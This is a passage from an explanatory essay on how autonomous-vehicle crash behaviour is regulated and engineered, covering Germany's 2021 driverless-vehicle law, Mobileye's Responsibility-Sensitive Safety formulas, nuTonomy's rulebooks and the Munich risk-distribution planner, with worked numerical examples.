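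The Commission's rules were recommendations. Some of them became law in 2021, when Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow vehicles without a driver to operate in areas that the authorities have approved. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill, set out the crash rules in section 1e, paragraph 2, number 2. The vehicle must be able to obey the traffic rules on its own, and it must have an accident-avoidance system. In translation, that system has to meet three requirements:

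- (a) its design must aim at avoiding and reducing damage;
- (b) if it cannot avoid harming one or another of several different legal interests, it must take their importance into account, with the protection of human life having the highest priority;
- (c) if it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must provide for no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics.

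Clause (a) applies to everything the system does. It would rule out a car that did not try to brake because a collision was certain anyway. It does not specify how to add up damage suffered by different people.

The "legal interests" in clause (b) are things the law protects, such as life, health and property. If a car can avoid a cyclist only by wrecking a parked van, it must hit the van. The clause is harder to apply when harm is only probable. If "highest priority" meant that protecting property could never justify any extra risk to life, the car could hardly drive at all, because every trip carries some risk. An engineer therefore has to decide how small a risk to life the car may disregard, and the clause gives no figure.

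Clause (c) adopts the Commission's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics such as age or gender, but omits its list of examples. It is not obvious whether a helmet counts as a personal characteristic. A model that predicts worse injuries for older pedestrians, because their bones break more easily, would bring age back into the calculation, and the clause would probably forbid using it to decide whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. The clause does not stop a car from slowing down near a school, because that involves no unavoidable choice between lives.

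These clauses omit two of the Commission's rules, the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of people who did not create the risk. Without them, section 1e does not clearly exclude the policy von Hugo described, since sitting inside the car is not a personal characteristic in the way age is. A court might still reject such a policy on constitutional or criminal grounds outside these clauses.

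The parliamentary debate did little to clear this up. The transport committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), changed many of the surrounding provisions but not the three clauses. In committee, the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for the amended bill, as did the Free Democrats. The Left and the AfD voted against it, and the Greens abstained.

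The clauses were still in force in 2026. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a survey completed on 28 May by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists them among the current requirements. They apply only to driverless operation, roughly SAE Level 4. The requirements for Level 3 cars, which still need a driver, include obeying traffic rules but do not rank lives or interests. Even Level 3 is rare, and Mercedes and BMW both announced in early 2026 that they would drop it from their ranges, citing high costs and low demand.

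### When the car has to stop and ask

Under the German Act, a driverless car can respond to many situations that its software cannot handle by entering a "minimal-risk state", in which it stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights. The bill defined this state by the safety of other road users and third parties, and the committee added the safety of the vehicle's occupants.

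A car must do this if it has a relevant technical fault, loses its radio link, reaches the edge of its approved area or could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. According to the German federal government, the car should normally pull up at the next opportunity rather than make an emergency stop, and how urgently it does so depends on how serious the problem is.

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line. Gerdes and Thornton would let the car cross if the penalty was low enough. Under the German Act, the car stops and sends a proposed manoeuvre, with data about the scene, to a person called the technical supervisor. The supervisor has to assess the proposal and may approve it only if the data are sufficient to judge it and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor approves, the car carries out the manoeuvre.

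The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre. In an unusual division of authority, the person decides whether the car may depart from the ordinary rules, but if the software detects that the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the car must refuse it and bring itself to a minimal-risk state.

The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously and may be responsible for several vehicles at once. Lawmakers insisted on a natural person because they feared that a company's internal organisation could interfere with the supervisor's duties. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls for allowing companies to take the role too. That might make large fleets easier to run, but it would also make it harder to tell who approved a particular manoeuvre.

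A person at a distance cannot help in the last second before a crash. The Act requires the car to request a manoeuvre early enough for that person to assess the data, which is impossible when three pedestrians are a few metres away. The software therefore has to act alone in the very cases that clauses (b) and (c) were written for.

### One pedestrian against three

Imagine a driverless shuttle bus approaching three people who have stepped into its lane. It cannot stop in time. It can brake in its lane, or it can brake while moving into the next lane, where one person is crossing. The shuttle is empty, and the software estimates the following risks of death (the numbers are invented):

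| | Brake in lane | Brake and change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each of the three | 40% | 0% |
| Risk to the one | 0% | 90% |
| Expected deaths | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Highest risk to any individual | 40% | 90% |

Clause (c) forbids the shuttle to weigh these people's lives by personal characteristics such as age, whichever group would benefit. If the three are in their eighties and the one is a child, a planner that counted each older person as half a life would reduce the 1.2 to 0.6. The shuttle would then brake in lane instead of changing lanes because of the victims' ages.

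The law requires the shuttle to reduce the damage as much as it can, so it has to brake. It must also sacrifice property before people. If a third path led into a row of empty parked cars and endangered no one, the shuttle would have to take it, however expensive the repairs.

The choice in the table remains. A shuttle programmed to minimise expected deaths will change lanes, while one programmed to minimise the highest risk to any individual will stay in its lane. The two rules endanger different people, but both appear to satisfy the three clauses, because neither uses a personal characteristic and both put life first.

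The duty to obey traffic rules could settle some versions of the case. If the one person were standing on the pavement, the duty would count against swerving, because the shuttle would have to drive onto the pavement. The duty helps less when both groups are in the road.

The Commission's vaccination argument supports counting lives only if the Commission's own condition is met, that everyone's risk falls in equal measure. If each of the four people was equally likely to be in any of the four positions, braking in lane would give everyone an advance risk of 1.2 / 4 = 30%, and changing lanes would give everyone 0.9 / 4 = 22.5%. All four would then have reason to accept the lane change beforehand. But someone who always walks alone never benefits from a rule that favours groups. In this case the rule raises her risk from zero to 90%, so the condition is not met.

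In Germany, braking in lane is probably easier to defend, because changing lanes moves the danger from three people to someone who was safe. A manufacturer could reply that clause (a) is about reducing damage and that changing lanes lowers the expected deaths from 1.2 to 0.9. The law's text does not settle which argument is right.

### Why leave it to a legislature?

Daimler's correction contains a good argument for legislation. The company said it would implement the legal framework and whatever society found acceptable, which amounts to asking someone else to decide. Unlike a carmaker's engineers, members of parliament have a mandate to decide how a city's pedestrians share the risk of being killed, and voters can remove them.

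A statute also applies to every manufacturer, so no company can attract buyers by promising that its software will favour the young, and pedestrians are covered by the same rule whatever brand of car is approaching. But Bonnefon and colleagues found in their surveys that people are tempted to buy cars that protect their passengers, and section 1e does not remove that temptation because it leaves the treatment of passengers open.

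Equal dignity is the most distinctively German part of the case. The Constitutional Court holds that the state may not treat innocent people as mere means of saving others, however large the benefit. A poll that favoured sparing doctors over homeless people would therefore give lawmakers no reason to allow that preference. The dignity argument seems to merit more weight than the argument from uniformity, because a uniform rule could still be unfair.

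The Commission itself worried that if the state prescribes the correct answer to a life-or-death dilemma, individuals no longer make that moral choice for themselves. This concern carries some weight for a driver deciding whether to risk her own life, but little for a driverless shuttle, where no driver is present to choose and the pedestrians never had a say.

The law's vagueness is a more practical problem. The worked example required a choice between two ordinary engineering rules, and an engineer could not tell from section 1e which to use. A more precise law would have required parliament to vote openly on whether a car may kill one person to save three, and it is understandable that parliament did not do so.

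The Act came four years after the Commission's report but still before the cars arrived, so the complaint that legislatures are slow is only partly fair here. The delays companies now complain about are mostly administrative. Bitkom objects that adding a few neighbouring streets to an approved area can amount to a whole new approval. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the biggest obstacle identified in studies and by industry bodies is the lack of international harmonisation.

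The law also does not address everyday risk, and this omission is more serious. As bidt points out, passing closer to a cyclist makes a collision both more likely and more harmful. Suppose that a slightly narrower gap raises the chance of a fatal collision from one to two in every 100 million passes. A fleet that passes cyclists 500 million times a year would then kill five more cyclists a year, while its passengers would arrive a little sooner. Clauses (b) and (c) would never apply, because no single pass involves an unavoidable choice. The manufacturer would decide how much room to leave, within the limits set by clause (a) and the ordinary traffic rules.

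The Act requires the vehicle's keeper to store data about accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, and the licensing authority can demand it. Regulators could use this data to notice patterns in the vehicles' decisions after they emerge, but that does not settle in advance how much risk a cyclist should bear.

### Britain, China and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It does not rank interests in a crash, as the German law does. The British standard covers everyday driving better than the German clauses do, since a careful driver leaves cyclists plenty of room. But it is little help when a vehicle must hit either one pedestrian or three, because careful drivers might disagree about what to do or panic. The Act became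 law in May 2024, and in June 2025 the government said it aimed to put it fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for research and development in driving automation in July 2025. Developers are supposed to put people and safety first, which is similar to the German ranking. However, the guidelines are not a statute, and a developer who ignored them would not risk being refused an operating permit, as is possible under section 1e.

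The most established United Nations rule is Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane. It allows them only on motorway-like roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned, so a car using one should rarely have to choose between its passenger and someone on foot. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Negotiators have since been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would have to deal with streets where people walk.

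The German, British and United Nations rules set requirements that a manufacturer must meet before its system may operate, while American regulators have relied more on recalling cars after a problem appears. Somebody still has to convert words in those rules, such as "careful" and "preventable", into distances and braking rates.

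## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: turning careful driving into formulas

In 2017, Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies carmakers with chips and software for driver assistance and self-driving, proposed a set of formulas for careful driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and tries to define what that duty requires of a car. A car that follows RSS should never cause a crash, although other road users may still crash into it.

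They make that exception because nobody can guarantee more. A car surrounded by traffic on a highway cannot stop other vehicles from hitting it, and a rule against ever being surrounded would keep it parked.

They wanted a proof because they thought test driving could never supply enough evidence. They estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and expected society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. To show this statistically, a company would have to drive roughly 30 billion miles, and then start again whenever it changed the planning software.

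### Five rules and a proper response

RSS puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if others fail to give it to you.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

Under the third rule, even a car with a green light must brake, if it has room, to avoid hitting another car that is stuck in the junction.

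For the first two rules, the model defines a safe distance lengthwise and another sideways, and treats a situation as dangerous only when both are too short. Two cars travelling side by side are always too close lengthwise, so the danger begins when one drifts too close to the other. The drifting car must then stop moving sideways. A car that comes too close behind another in the same lane must brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the required reaction the "proper response".

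When a car gets closer than the safe distance to the car ahead, it may do anything during a short response time except accelerate beyond a set limit. After that, it must brake at a set rate or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before the gap is safe, it may not set off until it is.

The proof that this works starts from the fact that a car cannot hit the one in front without first passing through a dangerous moment. At that moment, the gap is still just long enough for the proper response to succeed, so the car either restores the gap or stops in time. The same argument applies to the next dangerous moment. The rules do not conflict in heavy traffic, because the software calculates an acceleration limit for each neighbouring car and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that the rules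 for following another car prevent collisions.

### The safe following distance

The minimum gap between a car and the one in front is

d = v_r t + a t² / 2 + (v_r + a t)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- d: the safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car
- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- t: the rear car's response time
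- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_min: the least it will brake afterwards
- b_max: the most the front car will brake

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max while the rear car is still accelerating. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. By then its speed is v_r + a t, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping, which the rear car can also use.

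Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 21² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

If the rear car undertakes to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls to 36.75 and the gap shrinks to 22.0 m. Other assumptions give other gaps at the same speed:

| Rear car brakes at no less than | Front car brakes at no more than | Safe gap |
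|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 27.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 65.4 m |

In the last row, the car treats the vehicle in front as if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would keep traffic from flowing normally.

### Who sets the numbers?

The proof holds for every row of the table, so it cannot help anyone choose between the rows. Choosing which response times and braking rates to assume requires the value judgement that would otherwise go into setting the weights of a cost function.

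At 20 m/s, a gap of 40.4 m lasts two seconds and one of 22.0 m lasts 1.1 seconds. New drivers learn to leave two to three seconds, according to Mobileye's *RSS Explained the Five Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. With 5 m cars all keeping exactly to the formula, one lane could carry about 1,590 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,670 with the shorter. A higher b_min shortens the gap, but it also requires the car to brake harder in an emergency, which is rougher on its passengers and riskier for whoever is following.

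The safe distance from a pedestrian depends on similar numbers. For a pedestrian standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a delay of half a second and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 m/s². She could then move 0.25 m before reacting and another 0.25 m while stopping, so a car must be able to stay at least 50 cm from where she was standing. With an acceleration of 3 m/s², close to an estimate they cite for the sprinter Usain Bolt, that distance would grow to 94 cm. The fourth rule also requires an assumption about how fast a child hidden behind a parked car might run out. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* gives the example of a crowded school drop-off zone, where people drive extra carefully because children are unpredictable, and states that automated cars will have to make similar assumptions.

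RSS also uses these numbers to assign blame. Suppose a car follows another at 22.0 m, assuming that the driver in front will brake at no more than 8 m/s². A child runs out, and the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case, the following car hits hers at about 28 km/h. Under RSS she is responsible, because she braked harder than the model allows a front car to brake when the gap is unsafe. I doubt many courts would agree, and a regulator who chose 8 m/s² would need to know that the figure also limits how hard people may brake to avoid hitting a child.

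Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set these values because they determine what drivers may assume about each other. Mobileye still takes that position and gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars. The safest possible car would crawl along and block traffic, and no human drives that way. Mobileye therefore wants regulators to define how much risk is reasonable, as they already do in part with speed limits. Legislators can read and debate a handful of braking rates more easily than a cost function with hundreds of hidden weights.

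Fixed parameter values may not suit every road. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies in which values that matched average human driving could be too risky in bad conditions and needlessly cautious in good ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet or icy roads. In research, developers often choose the values. *SafeCast* (2025), which describes traffic-forecasting software, uses a reaction time of 0.8 seconds on highways and infers acceleration and braking limits from recorded traffic. Limits inferred this way reflect how people drive, including bad drivers.

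### Rulebooks

RSS specifies what a car must do to stay blameless, but leaves open how it should weigh its remaining goals against each other. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking those goals. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, and used the method in its cars.

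A rule in a rulebook is a formula that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, where zero means full compliance. The rules have an order of priority. When this order ranks every pair of rules, the planner compares possible movements on the top rule and uses each lower rule only to break ties.

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist, and its designers want it to leave her 1.5 m of room. It can pass inside its lane with a gap of 0.9 m, cross the lane line to give her more space, or wait behind her. With invented scores, the rulebook might look like this:

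| Rule, most important first | Pass inside the lane | Cross the line | Wait behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave 1.5 m of room | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep making progress | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second rule eliminates passing inside the lane and the third eliminates waiting, so the car crosses the line. If there is oncoming traffic in the other lane, crossing would violate the top rule, so the car waits. If the designers had ranked progress above room for the cyclist, the car would instead squeeze past her at 0.9 m.

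Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice with a stationary vehicle in the way. When clearance ranked above lane-keeping, the car crossed the lane line. When they reversed the ranking, it stayed in its lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

Ranking the rules prevents a large time saving from outweighing a small danger, as it might in a cost function. It also makes the thresholds very important, because avoiding a one-centimetre shortfall in clearance takes precedence over avoiding any delay. Censi and colleagues suggest keeping the safety rules at the top and learning the clearance from data, so that cars adapt to the local driving culture. That seems reasonable for passing parked cars, but where drivers habitually pass cyclists too closely, the car would learn to do the same.

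The rulebook in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules, so a government could fix the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues write that engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability.

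### Blame and harm

A car that never causes a crash avoids some of the dilemmas of the trolley problem, because a car that keeps its distance will less often have to choose whom to hit. Other dilemmas remain, because the action that keeps the car blameless may not be the one that does the least harm.

An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows the difference. They made the planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one coming the wrong way in the car's lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 m to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse, the car stayed in its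 lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues say that this second ordering captures the idea behind RSS.

The car has a good reason to stay in its lane, because swerving, as with the German shuttle, would move the danger to someone who has done nothing wrong. But a strict ranking goes much further and would have the car collide at 50 km/h with a motorcyclist who had strayed into its lane, even if it could have scraped a lawfully driven truck at 5 km/h. Planners that weigh risks would instead compare the two injuries.

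The fifth rule of RSS has a similar limit. It requires an evasive manoeuvre only if the manoeuvre respects the car's duties to everyone else. A car is not supposed to swerve in front of another car to save a pedestrian, even if the only result would be a minor bump. This limit protects bystanders from being injured because of a car's mistaken prediction, but it is hard to justify when the swerve would only dent a door.

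As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define it, an evasive manoeuvre must also avoid the collision completely. In their example, a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light when the approaching car is too close to stop. They say the car is not responsible if it hits her. Even if braking could reduce the impact from 50 to 20 km/h, which might well save her life, the fifth rule as written does not require it. RSS permits the car to brake, and presumably any competent designer would make it do so, but the duty to brake has to come from elsewhere. The German law imposes it by requiring systems to reduce damage. Censi and colleagues add a rule that measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car keeps slowing down even when a collision is certain.

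A car can also help other road users by departing from the proper response. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS can assign responsibility problematically in such cases.

Mobileye has rejected the charge that it built RSS to avoid liability. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, the company describes the model as a way to reach the highest safety standards and predicts a 1,000-fold improvement over human drivers. The prediction covers only "collisions caused by a properly engineered AV", which would exclude the pedestrian on the crossing.

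### What the car fails to see

The guarantee also assumes that the car correctly detects what is around it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead, the car cannot reliably obey even the first rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer with redundancy. They propose three sensing systems based on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), with the majority deciding whether a situation is dangerous. The car then makes a serious mistake only if two systems are wrong in the same way at the same time. If each system has a probability of at most p of missing a danger, and the same for reporting one that isn't there, the probability of either mistake in the combined system is at most

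6 c p²

where c measures how far the errors coincide, and equals 1 if they are independent. With p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 1, this gives 0.6 in a billion, which meets their target of fewer than one such mistake per billion hours. Developers could check each system separately with roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

The bound then depends on c. If the same conditions tended to confuse two of the systems, and c were 1,000, the bound would rise to 600 in a billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think a large c is unlikely because the sensors fail in different ways. In fog, for instance, a camera may miss an object while lidar reports one that doesn't exist. Their argument is plausible for weather, but less obviously so for an unusual object that none of the developers thought to include in the training data.

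Mobileye now treats errors in perception separately from errors in driving decisions. It argues that perception errors are matters of fact that developers can count and reduce, whereas driving decisions involve judgement. Its goal of zero failures applies only to the decisions. This is a sensible way to organise engineering work, but a perception error can injure someone just as badly as a poor decision.

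### The IEEE standard and current use

In April 2022, the international engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which covers the assumptions used in safety models, including RSS (IEEE, 2022). For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a developer's model must take into account. IEEE's working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

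IEEE 3321, a companion document from April 2025, guides developers step by step through applying the standard, including how to find suitable values for the assumptions. An amendment, which IEEE (2026) lists as published in May 2026, adds more scenarios and kinds of road user.

Researchers still use RSS, sometimes with changes. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls it widely adopted but intentionally conservative, and loosens its distance requirements to generate difficult test scenarios that a car could still physically survive. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses it as a secondary check on who was responsible for simulated conflicts, alongside driver models connected with United Nations Regulation No. 157, to test whether the verdict depends on the definition chosen.

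RSS also underlies the driving policy in Mobileye's own vehicles, according to the company's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Unwritten Rules of the Road*. In September 2026, Mobileye (2026) claimed that its Mobileye Drive system accounted for more than 60% of valid Level 4 testing permits in Germany. Mobileye (2026) announced in June that it also plans to open its own robotaxi business in an American city in 2027. It would then profit directly from shorter gaps and quicker trips, which strengthens its argument that regulators should set the numbers.

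Regulators have so far played a small part in IEEE's work. In May 2026, all eight voting members of the working group were companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Agencies such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attended as observers.

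## The Munich planner: distributing risk fairly among road users

A car that follows RSS keeps its distance and avoids blame, but it does not compare the harm that different people could suffer. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) wrote a planner that makes this comparison at every planning step. The planner estimates the risk to each person nearby for each movement the car could make over the next two seconds, then picks the movement that scores best on a formula meant to express fairness. They published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023, as *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, and made the code public.

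The approach comes from the ethics of risk, which studies when it is acceptable to expose people to harm that may never happen. Geisslinger and other colleagues had argued for it in an earlier article. In TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023), Poszler explains that attempts to apply traditional ethical theories had reached a dead end because, in many traffic situations, every option violated some principle. Probabilities allow finer comparisons. The question becomes how to divide the risk, as in Goodall's example of the car between a truck and a smaller car.

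### From possible paths to a risk for each person

The planner works in four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths and calculates the risk that each path creates for each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into those that are physically impossible, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones.
3. It calculates a cost for every path in the best group that isn't empty.
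4. The car starts along the cheapest path, and the planner begins again.

Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes candidate paths that combine different sideways positions with different target speeds. Each path covers two seconds, because longer ones took more computing time without significantly improving the planning.

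To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts where each of the other road users will be at every tenth of a second. Its input is up to two seconds of their past movement, the positions of their neighbours and a map. The network gives a probability distribution f(x, y) over possible positions instead of a single point, and the planner adds up the part of it that falls within the outline of the car:

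p = ∬ f(x, y) dx dy

The harm model starts from physics. When road users A and B collide, the sudden change in A's speed is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 15 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 5 m/s and weighs 100 kg with her bicycle. The square root gives the difference in speed, 10 m/s. The cyclist's speed changes by 1,500 / 1,600 of that, or 9.4 m/s, and the car's by only 0.6 m/s.

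A second formula converts this change into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁ Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger fitted the constants to American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The last constant depends on where the impact occurs on a vehicle. H is the probability that the collision causes an injury of grade three or higher on a standard medical scale, so the model does not distinguish a serious fracture from a death. It also leaves out property damage and, in keeping with the German law, personal characteristics such as age and gender.

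The risk to person i on a given path is the highest product of probability and harm at any moment t along it:

R_i = max p_i(t) × H_i(t)

A risk of 0.02 therefore means roughly a 2% chance of serious injury. The planner uses the highest value from any single moment as an approximation, because it cannot simply add up the chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments, which are not independent.

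Geisslinger kept the harm model simple partly because the planner has to do all this for every candidate path. TUM says the algorithm chooses among thousands of possible behaviours in "a fraction of a second", which is imprecise for software that has to choose again almost immediately.

### Four principles in one formula

The planner combines the risks in a cost function with four terms:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

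Here n is the number of road users, the w's are weights, and the terms are:

- J_B, total risk: the sum of all the risks R_i, divided by n
- J_E, equality: the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs
- J_M, priority for the worst-off: the greatest harm H_i that anyone could suffer on this path, raised to a power γ of at least 1
- J_R, responsibility: the sum of r_i × R_i, where r_i runs from 0 to just under 1 and measures how far person i is responsible for the danger

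The first term, which Geisslinger calls the Bayes principle, is utilitarian. The third, maximin, comes from John Rawls, the philosopher who argued that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its worst-off members.

Geisslinger shows why he would not use any of the first three principles alone. A planner that only minimised total risk would leave one person with a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm to keep another completely safe, even if the two could share a slightly larger total risk more evenly. A planner using only equality would choose certain disaster for two people over a small risk to just one of them. With maximin alone, it would accept certain harm of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to the other to avoid a 50% chance of harm of 1.0 for each. An expert group set up by the European Commission had also recommended combining several principles.

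The responsibility term reduces the weight of a risk to someone who has caused it. The planner calculates where each road user could physically and legally go. If a possible collision with a cyclist lies outside the area she may legally enter, the planner treats her as responsible and gives less weight to part of the risk to her. Motor vehicles also receive a small share of responsibility whatever they do, because their mass and speed create most of the danger in traffic.

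Discounting someone's safety in this way can reward the planner for endangering them. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, in the version posted in July 2022, subtracts w_B J_R without dividing it by n. Taken literally, with two road users, the first and last terms together would create such a reward for endangering anyone whose r was above one half. Geisslinger's dissertation adds the division, which removes the reward. He has not set values of r for particular offences, and doing so would be hard because, as the 2022 version notes, a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs morally from one running for his life, and the car cannot tell them apart.

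### Where the weights come from

For the first three weights, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions. Each question described two people and two options, without mentioning cars, and participants judged as outsiders. The idea of having them judge as outsiders also came from Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

In the survey's example question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of suffering a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second safe. Option B gives the first a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. Both options have an average risk of 0.24. Option B divides the risk more equally, but option A has the lower maximum harm, so a participant who picks A gives maximin more weight than equality. Nine such answers narrow down the participant's weights.

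Geisslinger had 247 participants after excluding people who had answered a question in under two seconds. Their average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. For 80.6% of them, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. A weighted sum therefore describes these people's choices fairly well. But about 80% of the participants were men, most came from Germany, and the largest age group was 20 to 30. Their individual weights also varied widely, so the average may not match what many of them believe.

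The survey weights may not transfer well to the road. The survey questions used unadjusted harm, while the planner first raises harm to the power γ to bring it into a range similar to that of the other terms. The maximin weight of 0.35 can therefore have quite a different influence in the car than it had in the survey.

### Overtaking a cyclist

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist, with a truck on its other side. On path A, the car passes close to the cyclist. On path B, it slows down and moves towards the truck. The numbers are invented, and the small risk to the truck driver is ignored:

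| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 2.5% × 0.8 = 0.020 | 2% × 0.6 = 0.012 |
| Risk to the car's occupant | 1% × 0.1 = 0.001 | 5% × 0.2 = 0.010 |
| Average risk, J_B | 0.0105 | 0.0110 |
| Difference in risk, J_E | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Greatest harm | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Path A has slightly lower total risk, but path B is better on equality and maximin. With the survey weights, the total-risk and equality terms add up to 0.0078 for path A and 0.0061 for path B. The maximin term also favours B, so the car moves over, which raises its occupant's risk and lowers the cyclist's.

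The result depends on more than the risks, because the maximin term is based only on the severity of harm, not on its probability. Suppose that on path B the cyclist has a 1.2% chance of a collision with harm of 1.0. Her risk is still 0.012, well below the 0.020 on path A, and the car is less than half as likely to hit her. But the greatest harm is now 1.0 instead of 0.8, and with a weight of 0.35 this difference outweighs all the others in the table for any permitted γ. The planner therefore selects path A, which increases the cyclist's risk even though the maximin term is meant to protect the worst-off.

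The equality term can also make the formula choose a path that raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's. Imagine a path C that is the same as path A for the cyclist but takes the car closer to the truck, raising the occupant's risk from 0.001 to 0.010. With equal weights of one third, the first two terms add up to 0.0098 for path A and 0.0083 for path C. The greatest harm is the same on both, so the formula ranks C above A. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Leaving responsibility aside, the formula does this whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. The survey weights avoid the problem, since 0.12 is less than half of 0.53, but the 2022 version of the paper used equal weights in its simulations.

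### How much risk is acceptable?

Before the planner compares costs, it checks each path against the maximum acceptable risk. If at least one path stays below the limit, the planner must choose from the paths that do, weighing the risk cost against comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost.

Geisslinger demonstrated the effect on a simulated country road, where the car came up behind a slow scooter with trucks approaching in the other lane. Without a risk limit, the car overtook because the penalty for driving slowly outweighed the risk. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter without needing a rule about overtaking.

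Such limits apply to only two seconds of driving, so they allow more risk than they seem to. An hour contains 1,800 two-second stretches, so a car that stayed exactly at a limit of 10⁻⁵ would cause a serious injury about once every 56 hours. At 10⁻⁷, it would cause one about every 5,600 hours. Most driving would presumably be well below the limit, but someone has to decide how close to it a car may come and how often. The Munich researchers suggest taking the safety of human drivers as a baseline and requiring considerably more, and they leave the number to public debate.

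### The simulations

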